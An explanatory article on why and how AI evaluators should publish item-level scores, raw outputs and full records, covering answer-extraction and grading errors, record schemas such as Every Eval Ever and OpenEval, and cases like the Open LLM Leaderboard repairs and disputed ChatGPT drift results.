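# Publishing item-level results and raw records of AI evaluations

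## From a model's answer to a published score

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of questions or tasks, scores each answer and publishes a summary, usually a single average. A benchmark is a standardised test that many groups run on many models. Researchers use benchmark scores to compare methods, and policy-makers and companies rely on them when deciding where a system is fit for use. Every benchmark run also produces a much larger body of material, which includes the exact text the model received, its reply, the answer that a program extracted from the reply, and the score on each question. Evaluators routinely discard this material once they have the average, according to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). Whether they should publish it instead, and how much of it, is an open question in AI research and policy.

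### One item from start to finish

Each question or task in a test is an item, sometimes called an "instance" or "sample". For example, an item might be "A school buys 50 chairs at $25 each. What is the total cost?" The test's answer key lists 1250 as the correct answer.

The model rarely receives the item on its own. A harness, the software that sends items to a model, collects the outputs and grades them, adds instructions to the question and may put a few solved examples before it. The resulting text is the prompt. The harness also fixes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The 2026 position paper proposes a data format that stores the original item and the adapted input separately, so that results from different test conditions are not mixed together.

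Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1250 and the model replies, "The total is $1,250.00". A human marker would accept this raw output, the text before any processing. A harness working through thousands of items has to reduce the reply to something it can compare with the answer key, a step called answer extraction. If the programmer expected replies like "The answer is 1250", the extraction rule might take the last unbroken run of digits. The comma and decimal point split "$1,250.00" into three runs (1, 250 and 00), so the rule returns 00. The grader is whatever turns an answer into a score, which may be code, a person or another model. Here it is a few lines of code that compare 00 with 1250, find no match and record a zero.

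Slightly better rules fail as well. One that allows for decimal points but not commas returns 250.00. One that strips the dollar sign and the comma returns 1250.00, but a grader that compares text character by character will still reject it, since "1250.00" and "1250" are different strings. The model's arithmetic is the same in every case, but the item scores 1 only if the program removes the symbols and then compares the two values as numbers.

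Then comes the average. If the test has *n* items and item *i* has the item-level score *s*ᵢ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the aggregate score is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose the test has 100 items, and the model solves 80 of them but writes 12 of its correct answers with a comma. The harness marks those 12 wrong, so the model's published score is 68%. A second model solves only 75 but writes plain digits and scores 75%. The weaker model ranks higher, and readers who see only the two percentages can't tell, because a model that failed 32 problems would also score 68%. This example is invented, but harnesses in real use have made mistakes of this kind.

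### What an evaluator can release

An evaluation record is everything the evaluator keeps about one attempt at one item: the prompt, settings, raw output, extracted answer, score and metadata such as the date and the model version. An evaluator can publish all, part or none of it. The list below gives the usual levels of publication, each adding to the one above it.

| The evaluator publishes | An outsider can check |
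|---|---|
| The aggregate score | How the model's total compares with other totals on the same test |
| Scores by category | Whether a good average covers a weak area |
| Item-level scores | Which items the model failed, and whether the average adds up |
| Raw outputs | Whether each answer deserved its score |
| Full transcripts with settings and grader output | How the model got to its answer, under what conditions, and what the grader made of it |

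A transcript matters most when the model works as an agent, acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line. It contains the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results, and the final answer may be a very small part of it.

The chair problem shows how a reader's conclusions can change with each level of detail. Category scores might show that the model does badly on problems about money, which a reader would naturally take as a weakness in that topic. Item-level scores would show that the failures cluster where the right answer is a thousand or more, but a model that struggles with large numbers would leave the same pattern. One line of the raw output is enough to tell whether the model or the grader was at fault. To see which grading rule went wrong, the outsider also needs the extracted answer, 00, which comes only with the grader's output.

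### Re-grading and re-running

Once the raw outputs are public, anyone can correct the score by writing a better extraction rule, applying it to the stored outputs and computing a new average. This is called re-grading, and it doesn't require calling the model. Re-running means giving the model the items again and collecting new outputs.

People often treat the second as the gold standard and the first as a convenience, but they answer different questions. Re-grading tests whether the original answers earned the original score. Re-running tests whether the model does as well on another occasion. That is worth knowing too, but many things may have changed in between: randomness alters the wording and sometimes the answer, the paper may have left out a setting, and the developer may have updated the model. Suppose an outsider re-runs the arithmetic test and gets 80% where the evaluator published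 68%. She has found a discrepancy and has no idea of its cause. It might be the extraction rule, the prompt, the temperature or a newer model. With the old outputs in hand she could test the first of these directly. (Re-grading is not always perfectly repeatable either. If the grader is a person or a language model, it may score the same output differently on a second pass, but then at least the grader is the only thing that has varied.)

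Information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, has kept raw outputs and scores for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). According to TREC, NIST hands out documents and questions, participants send back their systems' ranked lists of documents, and NIST pools and judges the lists. The submitted file, or "run", is the raw output, and NIST archives it. *Browsing and Searching Metadata of TREC* (Breuer, Voorhees and Soboroff, 2024) presents a database that covers more than 30 years of these experiments and links a run to both the submitted file and its score summary. Organisations must sign an agreement with TREC before they get access to the archive, and the agreement forbids them to use the results in advertisements.

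In these tests, human judgments about which documents are relevant serve as the answer key, and judges disagree a lot. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared the rankings of systems under different sets of judgments and found very high correlations between them. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, report that the judges' decisions in that earlier work overlapped by only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the rankings correlated at 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Their own study of a 2019 collection found even less overlap (0.15) and almost the same correlation (0.90), though some models fell markedly under the new judgments. Regrading the same systems against a second key mostly confirmed the first ranking, so regrading can support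 a score as well as undermine it.

TREC had less success with re-running. In 2015 the organisers invited participants to attach the code behind their submissions so that others could re-create them. *Promoting Repeatability Through Open Runs* (Voorhees, Rajput and Soboroff, 2016) reports that 79 runs came with code, spread over 19 repositories, and that the team could not re-create any of them. Nine repositories had missing or incomplete instructions, five produced compilation errors, and four were empty or had invalid addresses. The team deliberately stopped at what it called a good-faith effort, so more work might have made some of the runs repeatable. Other runs cannot be repeated because the system mines the live web while it searches, or follows a live stream of tweets, and so produces different results each time.

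Anyone with a copy of the submitted files and a set of judgments could score them. But Breuer, Keller and Schaer (2022) point out that a run file on its own gives little information about the experiment that produced it, and they propose a standard set of metadata to go with it. Settings belong in the fullest level of release for AI evaluations for the same reason.

### The demand for item-level results

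*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), a policy article in *Science*, put the demand for item-level results to AI researchers at large. Ellen Voorhees of the TREC studies was one of its 16 authors. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that the item-level results that would help are rarely available. In one of their examples, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but a breakdown showed that it got 34.5% of darker-skinned women wrong, against 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another, a breast-cancer screening system beat six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught.

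The article ends with four guidelines, the first two of which cover breakdowns by category and the design of benchmarks. The third is that researchers should make available all recorded results for each system on each item, including success or failure, response time and a partial or full trace of what the system did. The fourth is that they should provide information about the items, including the correct labels and any features that the benchmark's designers have annotated. Without this information, an outsider could see which items a system got right or wrong but not know what the questions were.

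Burnell and colleagues thought that release should be possible in most cases, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy. They argued, plausibly, that it seldom happened because cleaning and documenting results earns little credit, and because many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish the next finding first. They named HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) as an example of good practice, a benchmark whose developers had released item-level results for a variety of models across the whole test.

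The article also popularized the finding that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. The figure comes from Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), *State of the Art*, a survey of 400 papers from two leading conference series, 325 of them empirical. *State of the Art* examined whether an independent team could reproduce the work, and it defined "results" as the actual output of an experiment, such as the classes or decisions that a program produced. It found that 49% of the papers shared data, so the low rate for results was not simply due to a general reluctance to share. But the papers date from 2013 to 2016, before the large language models that most evaluations now test, so the 4% is not a measure of current practice.

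*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeats the earlier demand in stronger terms, calling for item-level data to accompany aggregate scores by default wherever law and ethics permit.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for release rests on five claims.

1. A published score depends on steps that the summary hides, among them the prompt, the settings, the extraction rule and the grader.
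2. Some faults in those steps, and some faults in how a model earned its score, show only in the records.
3. Re-running is not always a substitute. If it were, anyone who doubted a score could repeat the test and leave the evaluator's files alone.
4. Outsiders find faults that evaluators miss. Otherwise it would be enough for evaluators to keep good records and read them in private.
5. The costs and harms of release are small, or evaluators can reduce them, for instance by withholding some records or limiting who may see them.

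If all five premises hold, evaluators should publish their records unless they have a specific reason to withhold something. Each premise can fail separately, and for some kinds of test but not others. For example, an evaluator might accept the first four for a test of dangerous capabilities but reject the fifth.

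## What an evaluation record contains and how it is stored

The reply and the extracted answer are enough to explain the zero in the chair problem, but checking other doubts requires other fields. An outsider who suspects that the evaluator tested an older version of the model, or that a length limit cut the answers short, can check only if someone recorded the model version and the length limit when the test ran.

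### The fields of a usable record

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Item identifier, dataset version | Which question is this, and from which edition of the test? |
| Original item | What did the benchmark's authors write? |
| Prompt | What text did the model receive? |
| Model version, provider | Which model replied, and on whose servers? |
| Generation settings | How random could the reply be, and how long? |
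| Raw output | What did the model write? |
| Extracted answer | Which part of the reply reached the grader? |
| Grader and its version | What rule, program, model or person scored the answer? |
| Score | What mark did the answer get, and on what scale? |
| Errors and truncation | Did the attempt run to its end? |
| Time and cost | How long did the attempt take, and what did it cost? |
| Tool calls and results (agents) | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
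| Environment state (agents) | What files, software and network access did the agent have, and what did it leave behind? |
| Scaffold and its version (agents) | What software turned the model into an agent? |

The item identifier causes a lot of trouble. A harness can number items by position, so that item 17 is the seventeenth row of the file. If someone reorders the rows, the number then points to a different question. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on which all 1,000 position numbers in a repeat run matched the old records but none of the questions did. A content hash, a short string computed from the item's text, avoids this problem because any change to the text changes the hash. But fixing a typo then makes an old question look like a new one, so a careful record includes an identifier, a hash and the dataset version.

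A record also needs a model name that refers to a single version, such as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", because "gpt-4o-mini" may refer to different versions at different times. It should name the provider as well, because the same model can give different results through different hosting services or different versions of the software that runs it. Settings can also change during a test. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, can log such changes, along with when they were made, who made them and why.

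The extracted answer is easy to leave out because the harness uses it only briefly. Inspect's *Log Viewer* advises people who write their own graders to save the extracted answer and an explanation with the verdict. If the log holds only "C" (correct) or "I" (incorrect), nobody can later tell what the grader compared.

A score of zero can also mean several things. The model may have given a wrong answer, refused, run out of space before reaching the answer, or never replied because the connection failed. Evaluators disagree about which of these should count as failures, and readers can apply their own rule only if the record distinguishes these cases.

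For agents, the scaffold can matter as much as the model. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the computations in published papers. In the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 77.8% with Claude Code. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% with CORE-Agent and 42.2% with Claude Code, so a table that named only the models could show either one ahead. Runs with the same score can also differ in cost. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 solved 45.1% of the tasks with each of two scaffolds, at an average of $0.70 per task with one and $1.00 with the other.

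The state of the environment is probably the hardest field to store. Graders for coding tasks typically run tests on the files the agent leaves behind, so an outsider who has the transcript but not the files may be unable to re-grade the attempt.

### One complete record

Here is the chair problem as a full record. The test, model and harness are invented. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

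```json
{
  "item_id": "school-arithmetic-0017",
  "item_hash": "9f2c41d8",
  "dataset_version": "1.2",
  "original_item": "A school buys 50 chairs at $25 each. What is the total cost?",
  "reference_answer": "1250",
  "prompt": "Solve the problem and state the result. A school buys 50 chairs at $25 each. What is the total cost?",
  "model": "example-lab/model-a-2026-03-14",
  "provider": "example-lab API",
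  "harness": "example-harness 2.1",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "max_output_tokens": 200},
  "raw_output": "The total is $1,250.00",
  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "error": null,
  "extraction_rule": "last unbroken run of digits",
  "extracted_answer": "00",
  "grader": "exact text match 0.3",
  "score": 0,
  "score_scale": "0 = wrong, 1 = right",
  "started_at": "2026-04-02T10:15:07Z",
  "seconds": 0.8,
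  "input_tokens": 34,
  "output_tokens": 9,
  "cost_usd": 0.00024
}
```

The finish reason is "stop", which means the model ended its reply itself, so the reply was not truncated. The error field is empty, so the connection worked. The remaining explanation is the extraction rule, which is named in the record. If the model had worked as an agent with a calculator, the record would also need the call (50 × 25), its result, the scaffold's version and a description of the machine used for the run.

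### What three harnesses keep

HELM, lm-evaluation-harness (from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group) and Inspect all save much of this, but in different formats. Batzner and colleagues wrote programs to convert all three, and their account is a good guide to the differences.

| | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the per-item data | Two files in a run's directory, one for requests and outputs, one for scores | A separate file per task, if the user logs samples | The main log file |
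| Kept per item | Prompt, reference answers, outputs, request time, scores, token counts | Prompt, target answer, responses before and after filtering, the filter's name, scores | Input, target, output, full messages and tool calls, scores, token use, timing, errors |
| Item identity | An instance identifier, which can depend on position | Hashes of the source item, prompt and target | An identifier from the dataset, or else a running number |

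HELM splits each run across four or five files, so anyone who wants to see the prompt and score for one attempt has to join the files. In lm-evaluation-harness, the per-item file is optional, and an evaluator who didn't turn it on has only averages to release.

Inspect was built with agents in mind and logs the most. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, it saves the exact request and response by default for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails. It omits the rest to save space, though a user can choose to save them all. In most cases it also saves the provider's request and response IDs, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call.

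Storage space is a constraint when logging agent evaluations. The model receives the whole conversation so far at each step, so a log that stores every request in full repeats all the earlier messages each time. If each step adds one message, a 100-step run stores 5,050 messages instead of 100. Inspect's developers report that removing the repeats and changing the compression method shrank logs of typical agent benchmarks to about a tenth of their size. A single log can still reach several gigabytes.

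Converting these files into one format involves guesswork. On multiple-choice tests, lm-evaluation-harness can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options without having it generate an answer. The converter then enters the most probable option as the output, although the model never wrote it. Missing scores are more worrying. If HELM or Inspect left no usable score for an item, the converter compares the output with the reference answer and supplies one. If lm-evaluation-harness left no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the item incorrect. Anyone who averages the converted scores will then count that item as a failure of the model.

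Matching items by hash works well between two runs of the same harness but much less well between harnesses, where a shared format would help most. For HELM, the converter computes each hash from the full prompt and the first correct answer. Another harness may wrap the same question in different instructions, which would change the hash.

### Every Eval Ever

The converters belong to Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database. It grew out of a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Researchers at IBM, the Technical University of Munich and Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts models and datasets, lead the project with others. They gathered structured comments from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110. They included a field if some framework or publication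 already reported it, and if most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score and expected others to be able to supply it.

The format is a schema, a fixed list of fields that states what each may contain. One file describes one run of one model in five blocks of metadata:

- Source: who produced the result, whether it comes from an actual run or from a paper or leaderboard, and how the evaluator is related to the model's developer.
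- Model: the model's name, and the hosting service or local software that ran it.
- Configuration: temperature, number of samples, stop sequences (strings that end the model's reply) and similar settings.
- Results: one entry per metric, with the score, its possible range and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test and poor on most coding tests.
- Instance-level data: an optional pointer to the records of single items.

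The per-item records are stored in a companion file with one line for each item, or two if the item counts towards two metrics. Every line must include the input, the score and an account of how the harness found the answer in the output. The main file can store the companion file's number of lines and its checksum, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Each line also specifies one of three interaction types. A single-turn item, such as a quiz question, has one output. A multi-turn item has a list of messages instead, and an agentic item has a list of messages that includes the tool calls. The schema forbids mixing these formats, so a program can use the type to locate the model's response. The Inspect converter infers the type from the messages in a log and labels an item agentic if any message comes from a tool.

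A validation program checks each submission for required fields and correct data types before it enters the database. It flags likely duplicates but still accepts them. It cannot verify that reported settings, such as a temperature of 0, were the ones used in the evaluation.

Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, since other people's analyses may already depend on it. To correct a record, they add a new one, and the old one stays with a note that points to its replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a reason. Conflicting results can both be valid, so the database can store both. For example, it can store two scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, each with the name of the harness that produced it. Batzner and colleagues call the correction procedure a proposal, and nobody had yet disputed a contribution when they wrote.

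Inspect instead lets an evaluator change a score in the log itself. Its editing function keeps the old value, records who made the change and why, and recomputes the average. But Inspect's documentation also shows how to load a log, edit it directly and save it, which may leave no history of the change. For a published record, the rule of never overwriting seems safer.

### Same loss, different score

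The results block has a field for the metric's definition, and perplexity shows why it needs one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. At each step the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Add up the losses over the whole text to get *L*, divide by the length of the text *N*, and the perplexity is

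*e*^(*L* / *N*).

Lower is better. The formula leaves open what *N* counts. Scripts that came with GPTQ, a method for compressing models, count tokens. One of the figures that lm-evaluation-harness reports counts words, and another counts bytes. Batzner and colleagues give both the token and the word version for two models on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Per token | Per word |
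|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

The total loss is identical in both columns. A text has fewer words than tokens, so dividing by the word count gives a larger number. No fixed factor converts one column into the other, because models split text into tokens differently. The figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B.

Researchers use perplexity to measure how much compression damages a model. Suppose someone compresses Llama-2-7B with no loss of quality, measures a perplexity of 8.79 with lm-evaluation-harness, and compares it with the 5.47 in an earlier paper. The compression would seem to have badly damaged the model, even though both papers correctly reported "perplexity on WikiText". Raw outputs wouldn't explain the difference. The reader also needs to know whether the evaluator divided the total log-likelihood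 by the number of tokens or the number of words.

### OpenEval

OpenEval, the repository that accompanies the position paper calling for item-level data by default, organizes its records by item, while Every Eval Ever organizes them by run. Each OpenEval item has a list of responses from different models, and each response has its own model settings and list of scores. A researcher can see how every model did on one question by opening one entry. In Every Eval Ever, she would have to collect a line from each run's companion file and match them up. However, OpenEval repeats the model's settings with every response.

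The original item appears once, at the top, and each response has a separate section for the adapted input, any solved examples before it and any outside resources. If two evaluators wrap the same question in different instructions, both responses can still be stored under the same item. Hashes fail to match the two versions, but this structure keeps them together, though only if someone recognises them as the same question when the data comes in.

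OpenEval's home page shows a sample record from WildBench, a test made of real users' requests. In it, a user has asked for answers to a list of questions and complains that the chatbot answered only one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview writes the next reply, at temperature 0 with a limit of 12,000 tokens. The record contains the reply, the reason it ended and some of the model's reasoning text. GPT-4o grades the reply 0.78 using a checklist. The record includes the checklist, but its score entry has only the metric and the number. A reader can't see which checklist points lowered the score or which version of GPT-4o did the grading.

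*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that the repository contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The repository's home page gives undated figures of 8 million responses and 225,000 items. Coverage varies widely by dataset, from 11 to 252 models.

### Partial or complete records

Every Eval Ever is broader but much less detailed. Batzner and colleagues count 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. The model count is probably too high, because their list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and one for "Human". About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and academic papers rarely report much about test conditions.

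Batzner and colleagues also measured how often contributors filled in each field. They averaged the rates over the 31 formats, so a format with a few results counts as much as one with many thousands.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Inference platform (the hosting service) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
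| Number of parameters (the model's size) | 3% |

The platform is missing or "unknown" in 98% of results when every result counts equally. Some of those gaps may be harmless, because the schema has a different field for models that run on local machines, but the missing temperatures are harder to justify.

The designers chose to accept incomplete records. Only a few fields are compulsory, and contributors can leave out what they don't know. The argument for this is that most existing results are incomplete, and missing details, such as the temperature used in a 2023 paper, can't be recovered. Batzner and colleagues estimate that running everything in the database again with mid-priced or expensive models would cost about $221,000 to $368,000, assuming short questions and one attempt each. An incomplete record also shows which details are missing. If two scores disagree and one has no harness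 named, the reader at least knows to ask about the harness.

However, a partial record often can't serve its purpose. A score without a prompt, settings or outputs gives readers only the old summary in a new file format. And if contributors may write "unknown" for the harness, they have little reason to find out what it was. Jan Batzner told IBM Research that reporting habits shift once a community sets a new standard. That may be true, but the fill rates come from people who had no standard to follow, so they can't show whether a lenient one will change reporting habits.

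OpenEval is stricter about some things. It cannot store an average on its own, because every score must belong to a response and every response to an item. Contributors must supply the item's content and the benchmark's name, but they may leave some other required fields blank, including the benchmark's version.

The two policies suit different material. For old results, the choice is between a partial record and none, so a database should accept partial records and label the gaps. An evaluator who runs a new test has all the information when it finishes, so it is reasonable to ask for a complete record. Releasing the responses requires no further calls to the model, according to the position paper, though the evaluator still has to convert, check and upload the files. Evaluation Cards, a related project that displays results from Every Eval Ever, encourages disclosure instead by giving evaluators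 a better reproducibility rating if they report the decoding settings, the harness version, the number of attempts and a few other items.

### What the schemas handle badly

Both formats work best for recording one model's answer to one written question. Batzner and colleagues concede that Every Eval Ever only partly supports multi-agent runs, human preference votes and multimodal data (images, sound and video).

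A multi-agent run may use one model to plan, another to write code and a third to check it. Every Eval Ever's schema allows only one model per record, and OpenEval's response entries also name a single model. In Every Eval Ever's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the schema from July 2026, a reviewer asks how to submit results from systems that pass work between models. The answer is that support will come when the schema becomes more modular. Until then, a contributor can list the other models in a free-text field, but a search for their names is unlikely to find them there.

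Human preference votes are structured differently. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two models and pick the better one. Such a vote has no correct answer and involves two models, whereas each line in the companion file covers only one. A contributor could store the rating calculated from thousands of votes, but that is an aggregate score, and it depends on which other models people compared.

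Images make items harder to store and to tell apart. Inspect keeps images in its logs by default but lets users drop them to save space, and a log without them no longer contains the model's full input. Text-based hashes can also confuse items that contain images. If two items pair different photographs with the question "How many people are in this picture?" and the answer to both is 3, a hash of only the question and answer will be the same for both. OpenEval accepts content in almost any form, including images, but one contributor may save the image file and another only a link, which may later stop working.

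Some gaps affect even ordinary text benchmarks. The July list had 79 open comments and no resolved ones. One reviewer complains that Every Eval Ever has no marker for averages over a whole suite of tests, so HELM's "Mean win rate" looks like the score on a single benchmark and his software has no reliable way to distinguish them. Others disagree about whether an evaluator who wrote his own harness should enter "custom" or "unknown". This matters to anyone trying to explain a strange score, because "custom" means someone has the code and could be asked for it.

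## Extraction and grading errors found by reading outputs

When a model scores zero on an item it can solve, the fault is in the extraction step, the grader, the test or the delivery of the reply.

### Four faults

An extraction error occurs when the output contains the right answer but the harness misses it, as with the chair problem. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of an AI system that analyses data by writing and running code, describes a question whose correct answer was 0.61. The system computed 0.61, printed it and repeated it in words. But its code contained "round(probability, 2)", which rounds a number to two decimal places, and the extraction program picked out the 2. When a different extraction path picked out the 0.61, the answer passed.

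In a grading error, the harness extracts the right answer and marks it wrong anyway. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists several from the company's ranking of open models. The old grader treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers, and also 1/3 and 0.333333. (Strictly speaking, the last two are different numbers, so someone has to decide how much rounding to allow.)

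In a benchmark error, the answer key or the test is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a coding task whose hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes the tests and fails.

Sometimes the evaluator receives only part of a reply, or none of it. The connection may fail, the reply may reach a length limit, or the harness may be set to end generation at the wrong character. If that character is a full stop, an answer of 12.25 is cut to 12.

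*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit in which experts re-graded physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors. It counts any correct answer that the evaluator marks wrong as a grader error. That is enough to establish whether the model was right, but anyone repairing the harness also needs to know whether to rewrite the extraction rule or the comparison.

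| Fault | Least an outsider needs to spot it | What confirms the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | Raw outputs and the answer key | The extracted answer |
| Grading error | Raw outputs and the answer key | The extracted answer and the grader's rule |
| Benchmark error | The items and the key or tests | Outputs from several models that agree with each other and contradict the key |
| Delivery fault | Raw outputs | The finish reason, error field, stop rule and length limit |

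Item-level scores alone can only point to items that deserve a look, such as one that every strong model fails.

An expert can sometimes find benchmark errors without seeing any model outputs, which is unusual among evaluation errors. In practice, outputs help a lot, since few people will check thousands of answer keys by hand without some hint about where to start.

### The claim that ChatGPT had got worse

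The best-known re-grading of this kind dates from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. It reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that were "directly executable" fell from 52% to 10%.

The test consisted of 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise and an automatic judge checks their code. Chen and colleagues sent each reply to the judge exactly as the model wrote it. The June version had started putting three backticks before and after its code, which tell a chat window to display the text as code. The judge treated the backticks as part of the program and rejected it.

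The team had published all its prompts and responses, so an outsider could fix the June replies and score them again. A post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the result from the project's GitHub page: LeetCode accepted 35 of the 50 programs after the fix. It had accepted 26 in March and 5 in June before the fix, so the change from March to June was a rise of 18 percentage points rather than the reported fall of 42.

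The revised version of the paper includes the same comparison for both models:

| | As first scored | With non-code text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

Chen and colleagues still regard the change as a problem, because the prompt asked for the code only and extra marks can break software that expects plain code. That's a fair point about following instructions, but it doesn't support many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Because the outputs are public, readers can choose whether to measure instruction following or programming ability.

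The paper's mathematics result attracted even more attention. *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, a *Fortune* article (Confino, 2023), reported that accuracy at saying whether a number is prime fell from 98% to 2%. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would get full marks. The post also tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

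Re-grading could not have corrected that result, because the stored outputs contained no composite numbers. The list of items was enough to raise the suspicion, but confirming it required new runs, which were possible because OpenAI still offered both versions.

The revised paper adds 500 composites and reports that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. That doesn't quite fit the blog post's account either, since a March model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on the new set, not 84.0%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. The blog post used products of two primes and left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those are even or end in 5, so a model can identify them from the last digit.

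In both parts of this case, outsiders found the fault using public files. For the code, they could in principle have re-run the 50 problems while both versions were available, but sceptics could have blamed any difference on chance.

### Repairs to the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face no longer maintains, ranked thousands of open-weight models. It had two well-documented scoring failures, one of which re-grading could only partly fix.

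The earlier failure involved DROP, a benchmark in which models answer questions about a paragraph, often by counting or doing arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* reports that three weeks after the company added DROP in 2023, most models were scoring below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else.

DROP gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the key, and *R* is the share of words in the key that also appear in the answer, the score is

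*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Before comparing the words, the grader converts numbers to a common form, so that "10" becomes "10.0". The conversion failed when a line break followed the number. A model that answered 10 and then started a new line got no credit, because its "10" didn't match the "10.0" in the key.

A team from Zeno, which made software for exploring model outputs, then read the results of five models. It found that no model had got any decimal answers right, and that good models lost points by writing too much. Hugging Face traced both problems to a setting that ended each output at the first full stop, which cut decimal answers off in the middle. Models that answered correctly without a full stop carried on and invented the next question, and the grader penalised every extra word. With a correct one-word answer and ten extra words, *P* is 1/11 and *R* is 1, so the score drops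 from 1 to about 0.17.

Hugging Face re-graded the overlong answers by cutting each stored output at the first line break. The new scores correlated well with the models' results on other benchmarks. It couldn't recover the decimals, because an answer such as 12.25 had been stored as 12. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples to get correct scores. The full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time (the combined running time of many processors), much of it on DROP, so the company removed the benchmark.

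Several groups helped find the faults. Hugging Face noticed the low scores and found the number-conversion fault, Zeno found the patterns in the outputs, and users also reported problems. EleutherAI, whose harness the leaderboard used, helped establish that the harness followed DROP's official code very closely, so the faults had been in the official version for years. Hugging Face credited the "many eyes of the community", though private cooperation between the companies might have been enough to find the faults.

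The later failure affected the leaderboard's 1,324 hardest mathematics problems. Models had to end with a fixed sentence containing the final answer, and the prompt showed five examples of it. Many models put the answer in a box instead, as is common in typeset mathematics, so the harness extracted nothing and recorded a failure. The harness did extract other answers, but the program that converts them into mathematical expressions couldn't handle intervals, many matrices or "100%".

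In February 2025, Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to its leaderboard, using a new grader, Math-Verify. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. On the overall leaderboard, which averages several benchmarks, the top four models kept their ranks, but some others rose by 200 places or more.

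The average gain was under five points, but the old rule had lowered scores for boxed answers far more than for others, which affected some models more than others and changed the ranking. Suspicion arose because Qwen's scores were much lower than its developers had reported, and users complained about the same thing. Comparing two averages showed that something was wrong, but finding out that the models had solved the problems required reading the outputs.

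The new grader, Math-Verify, may also have faults. According to Hugging Face's table of repaired examples, it reads a boxed 41 as 4. That is probably a typo, but readers need the output to check.

### Disputed baselines in reinforcement learning

A similar dispute in 2025 was much harder to settle because the outputs weren't public. Several popular papers claimed that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, improved mathematical reasoning even when the rewards carried little or no information. In one, *Spurious Rewards*, a Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a 500-problem test after training with random rewards, compared with 28.8 points after training with rewards for correct answers.

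Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines (the scores before training) in seven such papers with figures from Qwen's developers and from standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the baselines were far too low. In quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. The researchers suspected that the low baselines came from the answer format, the extraction rules, the temperature, the length limit and the lack of solved examples in the prompt.

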